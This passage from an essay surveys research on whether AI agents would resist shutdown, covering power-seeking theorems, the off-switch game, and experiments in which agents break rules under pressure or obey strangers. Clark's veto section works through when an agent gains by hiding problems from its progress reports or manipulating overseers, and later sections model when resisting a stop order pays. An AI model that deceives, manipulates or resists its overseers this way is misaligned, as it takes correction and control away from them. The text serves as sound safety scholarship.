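Russell's line is plainly true of a robot whose goal is coffee. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether something similar holds for goals in general. They used Markov decision processes with a finite set of states, in which the agent's actions move it from one state to another and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, though it keeps collecting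 that state's reward.

A small example shows how the result works. An agent stands at a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other leads through a corridor to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Shutdown, the corridor and the three rooms have the rewards 1 to 5 in some order. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it tries to maximize only its average reward over an endless future, so the corridor's reward, which it receives once, makes no difference. It chooses shutdown only if shutdown has a higher reward than all three rooms. This is true in 30 of the 120 possible orders, and in the other 90 the agent avoids shutdown.

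"Most reward functions" refers to a count over every possible way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the values are, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of these arrangements, provided the agent could settle in some other state instead. Shutdown is only one state, and the agent can usually settle in many others.

The result depends on weak discounting. If γ is 0, the agent at the fork compares only the immediate rewards of shutdown and the corridor. Each has the higher reward in 60 of the 120 arrangements, so most arrangements no longer favor the corridor. The general theorem about shutdown covers agents that don't discount at all, and Turner and colleagues left the extension to very weak discounting for future work. Another of their theorems holds at every discount rate, but it requires one branch of the environment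 to contain an exact copy of the other, which they describe as hard to satisfy. The fork doesn't satisfy it, because shutdown gives reward immediately and the rooms give reward only after the corridor. Patience plays the same role in Elliott Thornley's shutdown theorem, where more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

Real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of their surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore considered decision rules ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. They found that a tendency to seek power requires only that the rule be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its objective can redirect its choices. The result therefore applies to less competent agents too, but "most" still refers to a count over shuffled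 objectives.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such a count is weak evidence of how any actual agent will behave. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through but never leave, where each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will go there, so designers could remove the threat by telling agents about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents prefer.

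The Dreamland case is a strong objection to reading "most" as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They maintain that without such information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour keeping options open. But people have a good deal of information about a deployed coding agent's goal.

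### Random goals and survival

Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, which is the assumption most favourable to the convergence thesis, and finds that the agent is still no more likely than not to prefer survival. He imagines an agent called Sia and, for each way the world might turn out, draws a number for how well it would satisfy her. The draws are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Given any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one. If she is only choosing whether to carry on or shut down, there is a 50% chance that she prefers to carry on.

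Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that give her more choices later, and towards keeping her present desires. The second bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved and holds for a similar reason, which is that the best of many options usually beats a single one. But Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as surviving. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives roulette, she faces the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible future choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

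The bias towards keeping desires is relevant to redirection. If Sia changes her desires, her later self will certainly choose outcome *a*. If she keeps them, she can still choose between *a* and *b*. Since Sia may also care about whether her desires change, there are three possible results to compare, two of which require keeping them. If the value she places on each result is drawn at random in the same way, the result she prefers will require keeping her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the stronger claim that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to preserve its goals. If the paper is right, an agent that lets an engineer replace its goal need not be making a mistake, even if many agents would prefer to keep theirs.

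Tarsney wrote his paper partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. He replaces the discounted rewards of the earlier theorems with decision trees in which an agent may value final outcomes in any way, and concludes that power is a convergent goal in at least some sense. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A program that moves billing records has little chance of that.

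Clark gives a simpler reply. If a goal takes time and needs the agent to keep working, stopping the agent early leaves the goal less fully achieved. This doesn't depend on drawing goals from any distribution, so the second premise can be true of a particular agent even if it is false of most possible minds. That seems right, and it makes the second premise better supported for working agents than for Sia, because developers set tasks rather than drawing goals at random, and most tasks need the agent to keep running until they are done. But an argument that depends on the particular task doesn't support a prediction about every capable agent whatever its goal.

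### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows down an agent's goals but may not fully determine them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the video game CoinRun as an example. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

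Krakovna and Kramar call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for that goal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals, each equally likely. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One action there shuts the agent down, and others lead to states it can return to again and again.

Suppose the agent has learned a goal under which shutdown is the best choice. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit produces another goal, which is just as compatible with training if neither state came up in training. Under this new goal the agent avoids shutdown, because it can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. With *n* such revisitable states there are *n* different swaps, so every goal under which the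 agent chooses shutdown has at least *n* counterparts under which it avoids shutdown. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

Here too the agent must give enough weight to later rewards. The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than one. If the agent first reaches a state on its tenth step and can revisit it every ten steps after that, the discounted visits add up to 9.6 with a discount factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.9 they add up to only 0.6, so the state is not counted.

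In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. Thorstad gives the example of an unattended pet albino snake. Most people who came across it would walk away, and adding further options, such as using the snake to scare children, would hardly change that. Yet on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that had never encountered an albino snake would be at least as likely to steal it as to leave it, even if training had taught the agent not to steal goats or garden snakes. Trained models instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent might similarly learn that it should honour requests to shut down.

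This objection succeeds if *n*/(*n* + 1) is read as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar list both the random choice of goal and the complete break between training and the new situation as simplifications they would like others to relax. But the objection doesn't show that agents will generalise in the right direction. An agent that learned from thousands of coding tasks to get past whatever stops it from finishing could apply that lesson to a stop order as smoothly as it applies a lesson about theft to a new snake. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and he thinks adding more would be sensible.

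### Oversight as a cost, even to a benevolent goal

Clark's own argument concerns the standing possibility of an interruption, before anyone has ordered one. He calls people's power to change, suspend or end an agent's work a veto. Let *X* be what the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever used the veto, *v* the chance that someone uses it, and *L* the expected loss when they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

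*X* − *vL*.

For the coding agent, *X* is 0.95 and *L* is 0.85. If there is a 4 per cent chance that the engineer will stop it on a given night, its expected loss from oversight is 0.034. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.0085. The agent does better with an engineer who is less likely to stop it, and so would an agent with any other goal that a stop would set back. Clark admits that this claim is "nearly analytic" with its conditions attached.

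The main condition is that the agent's goal is settled, and Clark extends this to the agent's confidence in its own work. An agent may be certain of its goal and still expect people to catch its mistakes. Suppose some stop orders arrive when the coding agent is about to wreck the migration. In those cases, continuing would give it no chance of finishing by seven, while stopping would leave the usual 10 per cent chance. Given its goal, the agent should stop if more than about nine in ten orders are of this kind. If the goal also counted wrecked billing records as −5, a share above one in seven would be enough. An agent with a narrow goal has little use for correction because most of the damage it could do doesn't count under that goal. Uncertainty about the goal itself can also make a stop order worth following.

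The argument applies even to agents whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent can't achieve its goal by getting rid of people, but it could still gain by making them less likely to use the veto, for example by managing what overseers know. Overseers sometimes intervene because of legal liability, commercial rivalry or political pressure, and such interventions may reduce welfare, so a benevolent agent could expect to do more good with less oversight.

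A goal of increasing people's welfare would count the harm that manipulation does to them, but Clark estimates that this harm could be small compared with the gain. He supposes that about 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion, hold a veto over frontier AI. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and manipulation harms only those it deceives, then even destroying these overseers' entire welfare would reduce the total by about 2.5 millionths. A manipulation that gained a thousandth of what the goal could achieve would produce a gain 400 times as large as that loss.

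Clark stipulates the figure of 20,000, and the comparison assumes that the most the agent could achieve equals the whole population's welfare. The result also depends on the theory of welfare. If living under unaccountable power is bad for everyone subject to it, the harm falls on billions of people and the ratio no longer matters. The ratio also doesn't matter if the goal treats people's autonomy as a limit on what the agent may do, so that no gain in welfare can justify violating it. Clark accepts both exceptions. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a kind agent will be obedient, but it doesn't settle whether manipulating overseers would be worth the risk.

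### Knowing about the switch, and the price of using it

The power-seeking theorems assume the third premise. An optimal policy is one that an agent would choose with complete knowledge of its environment, including the off switch. A real agent has to work out from files and messages that a particular script can stop it, and many agents with the right permissions may never do so. More capable agents are more likely to, which is why Clark holds that two agents with identical goals can pose very different risks if one has a better understanding of the people who control it.

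For the fourth premise, Clark sets out what an agent would have to weigh. Besides complying, it could make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove their power to intervene. An attempt succeeds with probability *q* and then recovers an amount Δ of the cost of oversight. The attempt itself costs *c*. With probability *p* it provokes an intervention that brings a loss of *d*′, in place of the ordinary expected cost of oversight, *d*. Leaving aside any help from people that the agent would forfeit, its net gain over complying is

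*q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

Suppose the coding agent considers leaving problems out of its progress reports so that the engineer worries less. With invented numbers, suppose this has an even chance of working and would recover 0.02 of the 0.034 that the agent loses to oversight. Writing the reports uses up 0.001, and if the engineer notices, the agent loses the full 0.85. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the agent ends up 0.073 worse off than if it had been honest. It gains from the deception only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.1 per cent. The engineer seldom intervenes anyway, so the agent has little to recover compared with what it could lose. Clark concludes more generally that the incentive to manage oversight is weakest where people already have little reason to step in.

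By 4.40 the order has arrived, and the threat of a stop can no longer deter the agent because it is about to be stopped anyway. If the agent cares only about this migration, it has nothing further to lose, so trying to finish is worthwhile if it has any real chance of succeeding.

An agent that also cares about ten later jobs, worth 9 to it in total, keeps them if it accepts the cancellation. It loses them if it resists and the engineer responds by shutting it down permanently. The agent gains 0.85 if resisting works and loses 9 if it fails, so it should resist only if the chance of failure is below about 9 per cent. A long horizon gives an agent more reason to avoid permanent shutdown, but also more reason to accept a cancellation. It can support cooperation as long as the agent expects people to notice resistance and to let it keep working if it complies.

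### What else the agent values

Thorstad's central objection is to the fifth premise, which the usual arguments for convergence address least. He has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may likewise have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on would then serve some of its goals and frustrate others. Nobody can predict its choice without knowing its goals and how much each one counts.

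Thorstad offers evidence that AI systems may have such values, using Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad presented this case to GPT-4o, now an old model, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad way of achieving a goal when someone asks about it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do several hours into a task, when nobody has raised the question.

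Thorstad is also arguing against a much stronger claim than the one at issue here, namely that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. An agent would need very little regard for people to do that. But an agent that cared a good deal about the engineer's wishes could still finish a migration before obeying a stop order, if it decided that twenty more minutes would do no harm.

It also matters how the agent weighs those wishes. Suppose it values obeying the engineer at 2, on the same scale as its other goals. It stops at 4.40, because only 0.85 is at stake in the migration. If it also counts the ten later jobs, it would lose 9.85 from a permanent shutdown, so it resists. A fixed value for obedience can be enough on a short task but too small on a long one, because the stakes grow with the horizon. The agent would have to value obedience more as the stakes grew, or treat a stop order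 as a rule that no gain can outweigh. People's scruples about robbing banks seem to be more like a rule, since few people become more tempted when there is more money to steal. An agent could have a similar scruple about stop orders, but it wouldn't come from a goal such as finishing the migration.

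## Whether skill at long tasks requires overcoming human objections

If being good at long tasks required overcoming everyone who objects, a capable agent would find it hard to keep respecting stop orders. Nate Soares, first author on *Corrigibility*, made roughly that case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. His argument doesn't assume that an agent maximises anything, so the objection that language models aren't maximisers doesn't refute it.

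### Soares's argument

An agent working on a long task sees only part of a large world and keeps running into surprises. Nobody can plan for all of them in advance. If twenty separate surprises could each happen or not happen during the overnight migration, a complete plan would need over a million branches. The agent has to deal with each obstacle as it comes up and then return to the same target. If it switched targets after every setback, it would seldom reach the one it started with.

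Soares calls this pattern "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of its feelings or inner workings. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

Soares says that under that definition, the link between long tasks and wanting is close to a tautology. Being good at long tasks and wanting both mean reaching targets despite obstacles. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent moves also reliably steers the board towards checkmate. Soares allows that both properties come in degrees.

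Soares adds two claims that are not tautologies. One is that an agent may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on, as the CoinRun agent did. His example is human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented birth control. The other is that the agent will also use its skill at overcoming obstacles against its developers. Soares writes that when they see it pursuing the wrong target and try to shut it down, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench".

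Steven Byrnes, who reviewed Soares's essay in 2024, thought its main insight was that people worried about AI are relieved that language models don't doggedly pursue distant goals, while investors see this as a defect. These investors want an AI that can found and run a company, so they are paying engineers to fix the defect.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection to long tasks. Suppose a system is good at working out which action would produce the most *X*. To test whether it wants *X*, Christiano would ask it which action would produce the most *Y*. If it keeps steering towards *X*, it wants *X* in a way that should worry people. If it answers the new question equally well, it was only applying a general skill at predicting what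 actions lead to.

Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so by Soares's definition they already want things. But people can give them a different goal with a new prompt, and Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control what a system wants. He thought it was a sleight of hand to define any successful agent as wanting its goal and then conclude that it will undermine safety measures.

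According to Christiano, a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that went along with reward throughout its training. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's account of where wanting comes from. His view also makes the danger depend much more on what training rewards than on how long the task is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose view was close to Soares's, answered that an agent that wants whatever its prompt asks for would be very safe but would still want something. He thought that whether people can see and control an agent's wants was a separate question to settle afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt replied that in the language-model agents of 2023, people had built the goal-pursuing part out of prompts and ordinary software, and could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He compared such an agent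 to an employee who thinks only about the current assignment while a manager worries about the long term.

Both men thought this reassurance might not hold if models were trained heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Reinforcement learning is now a common stage in training models to reason, so training is much closer to the condition they worried about in 2023.

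### Which obstacles the skill covers

Christiano and Soares disagree about whether skill with one kind of obstacle carries over to another. If Christiano's description fits the overnight coding agent, it treats the engineer's order at 4.40 as another prompt and turns to it as readily as it turned to the migration, whereas if Soares's description fits, it treats the order as another obstacle.

Any agent's "wanting" covers only a certain range of obstacles. A chess program can overcome any legal move, but it does nothing about a person closing the laptop. Doing well at a task requires an agent to overcome the obstacles that the task contains, while resistance requires it to overcome a stop order as well. The near-tautology therefore implies resistance only if agents can't do long tasks well without overcoming stop orders, and Soares doesn't argue for that. He does give a reason to expect the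 skill to spread, which is that an agent that understands unfamiliar obstacles and finds ways past them doesn't need to learn each kind separately. That makes it likely that a capable agent *could* get past the engineer, but leaves open whether it would try.

A good roofing contractor brings tarpaulins when the forecast is poor and finds another supplier when the slates don't arrive. When the homeowner dismisses her, she leaves, even though dismissal stops the work more completely than rain does and she could probably think of ways to stay. Leaving doesn't make her any worse at dealing with rain. A contractor who kept working after being dismissed would be a bad one, because nobody would want the work.

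A defender of Soares can answer that the contractor does pursue a target through every obstacle, but that her target is to earn a living and keep a good reputation. Dismissal hardly threatens that target, and packing up serves it. I think this answer is right about the contractor, but it weakens Soares's argument considerably. "Finish this roof" and "finish roofs that clients want" lead to equally persistent work unless the client dismisses the contractor. An agent may need to hold *some* target firmly to do long tasks, but that doesn't determine which of the two it holds. The prediction of resistance then depends on Soares's claim that developers will fail to instil the target they intended, and he says he offers even less argument for that claim than for the rest.

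Byrnes, like Thorstad, thinks that an agent's other values, such as integrity, could outweigh its desire to finish a task. He lists two other possible solutions that the essay doesn't discuss: designing the agent's desires so that turning against people never appeals to it, and not building agents that pursue long tasks alone.

### Telling a stop order from a fault

Unlike the contractor, who knows she has been dismissed, a software agent may not know it has been stopped. If the engineer stops the migration at 4.40 by cancelling the agent's database password without telling it, the agent sees "access denied", just as it would if the password had expired. Looking for another valid password is often a sensible response to an expired one, and the skill to do so makes the agent useful when something breaks. But if the agent uses that skill here and carries on, it has resisted an authorised stop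 without recognising it as one.

Suppose one access failure in fifty is deliberate. An agent that sees only the error should think a fault 98 per cent likely. Now suppose engineers attach a notice to every deliberate stop, and the same notice appears by mistake in one fault out of a thousand. When the agent sees a notice, the chance that the stop was deliberate is about 95 per cent. A simple notice is therefore usually enough for the agent to recognise a deliberate stop, provided it can interpret the notice. To do so, it has to represent the source of the interruption, the authority behind it and its purpose.

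Current models can keep track of who sent a message when it is labeled. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks that required breaking a rule to complete. When an agent stopped early, the software running it sent a reminder to continue. The reminder came through the same channel as the user's messages but was labeled as not written by the user. In a judged sample of runs with reminders, the agent had mistaken a reminder for the user's permission in only 4 of 91 rule violations.

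It is harder for an agent to judge who has the authority to stop it. Perez contrasts AI agents with escalators. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, because the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, but control of AI agents is divided among many parties, and it is often unsettled who may stop what. Agents can also be too willing to obey people who lack authority. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which people asked agents they didn't own to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. An agent with judgement this poor has no good policy for stop orders. If it obeys everyone, any stranger can halt the migration, and if it ignores doubtful orders, it will sometimes ignore the engineer.

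The purpose of a stop affects how the agent should carry it out. Finishing the current write to the database does no harm if the engineer needs the server for ten minutes, but every further write makes things worse if the migration is corrupting billing records. Knowing the purpose also keeps the agent from following the instruction literally while defeating its purpose, for example by halting the migration but letting a scheduled job restart it at five. But an agent that reasons about purposes can also convince itself to continue because the engineer really wants working billing software. The agent should therefore use the purpose to decide how to stop, and the source and authority of the instruction to decide whether to stop.

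### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Chin describes resistance to correction as persistence taken too far, in which an agent mistakes an obstacle it shouldn't overcome for one it should. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that confusion isn't the whole problem, because giving agents better information wouldn't solve it.

One study tested 12 openly available models on 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each conflict task, a user hands over some work and leaves, and the agent can complete it fully only by overriding a requirement the user has no power to waive. For example, a payment might lack one of its two required signatures while the approvers are away, so an agent that follows the rule has to leave part of the work undone and report back. A missing signature means that someone whose agreement is necessary hasn't given it, although this isn't the same as an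 order to stop.

Each conflict task ran with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the task through, plus up to six reminders if the agent stopped early. Averaged over the models, the violation rates were:

| Where the agent learned of the rule | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
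| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Under pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came from agents that had seen the rule before they first used a work tool, so hardly any came from missing it. In the judged sample, agents had written the rule in their reasoning before 87 of 98 such violations. They most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding it. In one case, the agent noted that an emergency payment option was meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and then used it anyway.

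Telling an agent to persist makes it less likely to respect other people's objections, which gives Soares some support. Half of the added violations happened before any reminder arrived, so a few sentences at the start were enough to cause these. Still, where the rule appeared mattered more than whether anyone had asked the agent to persist. Agents broke the same rule far less often when the user had stated it, which suggests that engineers can rely more on a direct order than on a policy document.

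Under the same pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent. Such a spread would be surprising if overriding objections came with persistence. But a low violation rate can also mean that a model did little work, as seems partly true of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so the rates alone don't show that the models that broke few rules did the tasks as well as the others.

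### What training for finished tasks might teach

These agents persisted because someone told them to. Training could build the same tendency in. Let *s* be the share of training runs that contain a legitimate stop, *r*₁ the reward for obeying it and *r*₂ the reward for finishing anyway. Averaged over all runs, an agent that obeys stops earns more than one that ignores them by

*s* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

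If no training run contains a stop instruction, an agent that finishes work only while people want it earns the same reward as one that finishes regardless. If one run in a thousand contains a stop, and the grader gives 1 for obeying it and 0 for defying it, obedience raises the average reward by only 0.001 per run. If an automatic grader checks only whether the work is finished, an agent that stops early earns nothing, so training rewards ignoring the stop.

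Researchers at Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist shutdown, conjecture that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding already teaches them to work around obstacles, including some of their instructions, according to Chin. Lee and colleagues cite a recent incident in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

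A more direct test is to follow one model through its training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from successive stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally went through reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Alparslan and colleagues gave it the same 76 prompts at 16 points in this training. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour.

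| Stage of training | Responses judged to show instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

On these figures, reinforcement learning as a whole made such responses much rarer. The evidence for the early peak is weaker than the evidence for the later fall. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the further rise to step 200 was six prompts out of 76. By the next saved copy, the rate was back at 38.2 per cent. The two judge models that Alparslan and colleagues compared also agreed least at the peak, on 55 per cent of responses, against 88 per cent for the final model. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end, but it was not measured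 in between.

This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to pursue instrumental goals. It is weaker evidence about agents on long tasks, because the checker rewarded things like correct answers in mathematics and code, so the training probably offered few chances to learn how to get past a person. The model also only had to describe plans in words. One prompt, for instance, was about how it would handle influential sceptics planning to attend a climate conference. Alparslan and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or some hundreds of words. If the later versions of the model used more of those tokens for preliminary reasoning, some responses may have ended before they reached a plan.

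In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to Christiano's test of asking for *Y* after *X*. They replaced the task description partway through recorded tasks and left everything else unchanged, choosing new descriptions that made the next recorded action wrong. Then they counted how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, took that action anyway, before and after reinforcement learning in three simulated environments: a household, a science laboratory and an online shop.

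| Environment | Before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After training with contrasting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.4% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Laboratory | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Shop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at switching to a new goal in all three cases. This is a problem for anyone relying on a new prompt to redirect an agent, although the trained model still usually avoided the old action.

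However, these agents seem to be continuing a familiar sequence of actions more than defending a goal. In a related test, a larger model trained on recorded examples correctly restated its new task, putting two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Liu and colleagues also replaced task descriptions with the meaningless string "xxxx" and let models ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol carried on anyway in 81 per cent of its responses in the household environment, although it may sometimes have guessed the goal from its earlier actions. An engineer trying to redirect such an agent would still meet resistance, but not because the agent had an incentive to resist.

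The last column of the table comes from a modified form of training. Liu and colleagues took some of the model's poorer responses, paired them with similar but different tasks, and trained the model away from giving those responses there too. When its instruction changed, the model then kept the old action less often. It also became more successful on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. Its success rate in the household environment was 59 per cent, against 47 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and it gained about 4 percentage points in each of the other two environments. The tasks were short, at most 30 steps, and the model had to follow a changed instruction, not an order to stop. But if skill at a task required an agent to resist what people now asked of it, making the agent more responsive should have reduced that skill.

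## The off-switch game

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark argues that oversight is a disadvantage to an agent, except when the agent is unsure what people want and takes a stop order as evidence about it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, worked out when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is usually quoted for the opposite conclusion, that an agent would resist being switched off.

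### Three moves

A human and a robot play the game, and the robot moves first. It is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know *U* and can only assign a probability to each value *U* might have. She knows *U*, although she couldn't have described her preferences accurately enough for anyone to program them in. The robot has three moves:

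- It can act at once, which gives the human *U*. Disabling the off switch counts as this move, and so does any other way of bypassing her.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, also for 0.

Suppose the overnight coding agent plays this game, and the action is to finish the migration and move live billing to the new database. Before any order arrives, the agent can disable the stop script and carry on, leave the decision to the engineer, or shut itself down. The agent's goal in earlier examples was to finish the migration, but here it is to achieve whatever the company would value, and the migration is only its best guess at what that is.

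The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action worth *U* go ahead, then

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

When the robot expects the action to do good, the better alternative is to act. Acting and waiting lead to the same result whenever the human approves, so they differ only when she stops the robot, and the formula reduces to

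Δ = E[−*U* × (1 − π(*U*))].

Δ is the robot's incentive to let the human decide whether an action goes ahead, compared with the better of acting without her and switching itself off. *U* is the action's value to her, and π(*U*) is the probability that she allows it. When the robot expects the action to be useful, the better alternative is to act. Letting her decide then changes the outcome only if she stops the action, so Δ = −E[*U* × (1 − π(*U*))]. Each harmful action she would stop adds to the incentive, and each useful one she would stop subtracts from it. When the robot expects the action to do harm, the better alternative is to switch itself off. Letting her decide then changes the outcome only if she allows the action, so Δ = E[*U* × π(*U*)]. In general, Δ is the smaller of these two expressions.

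### Why a reliable human is worth waiting for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a human rational if she lets the action go ahead when *U* is zero or more and stops it when *U* is negative. Such a human stops only actions with a negative *U*, so −*U* is positive and the expression for stops can't fall below zero. She approves only actions with a *U* of at least zero, so the expression for approvals can't either. Δ is therefore never negative, and the robot never does better by bypassing her.

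If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both expressions are greater than zero, so waiting is strictly better than either alternative. This holds even if the chance of harm is one in a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

A robot that is certain of *U*, by contrast, can never gain by waiting, and it avoids a loss only if the human is certain to make the right decision. If *U* is positive, Δ = −*U* × (1 − π), which is zero if she is sure to approve and negative otherwise. If *U* is negative, Δ = *U* × π, which is zero if she is sure to refuse and negative otherwise.

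Suppose the coding agent thinks that switching billing over has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 10 per cent chance of sending every customer a wrong invoice, which is worth −50. Acting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the engineer never makes a mistake, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Real engineers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the switchover is good or bad, waiting is worth

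0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 50 = 9 − 14*e*.

The agent does better by waiting as long as this is more than 4, so it will defer to an engineer who is wrong up to 36 per cent of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the switchover is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 − 14*e* | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4*e* | 5% |
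| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

### What a stop order tells the agent

The theorem requires the human's decision to be related to *U*. If the engineer stopped the agent on three nights in ten regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 4 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike, which does damage and provides no information, so the agent has an incentive to protect itself.

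An order to stop from someone who knows the situation is different because it is evidence that the switchover would be bad. Suppose the engineer is wrong one time in ten. Out of 100 nights, 90 are good for switching over, and the engineer mistakenly stops the agent on 9 of them. The other 10 are bad, and the engineer correctly stops it on 9. When the order arrives at 4.40, the agent should think the switchover is as likely to be bad as good. Going on would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so the agent stops because stopping now serves its own goal better.

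An agent that began the night 99 per cent confident that the switchover was good would respond differently to the same order. Out of 1,000 nights, it would expect 99 mistaken orders to stop and 9 correct ones, so after the order it would put the chance of a bad switchover at only one in twelve. Continuing would have an expected value of 5, so the agent would prefer to finish.

This reasoning always gives the same result as the formula. An agent that expects its action to do good will leave the switch alone only if a stop order would change its mind. It treats the order only as evidence about the company's interests, so its obedience is conditional, much as Castelfranchi described for agents with goals of their own.

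### Which mistakes matter

The human can wrongly stop a good action or allow a bad one, and these mistakes affect the agent differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) proves that five numbers determine the agent's choice, however its beliefs are distributed: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case.

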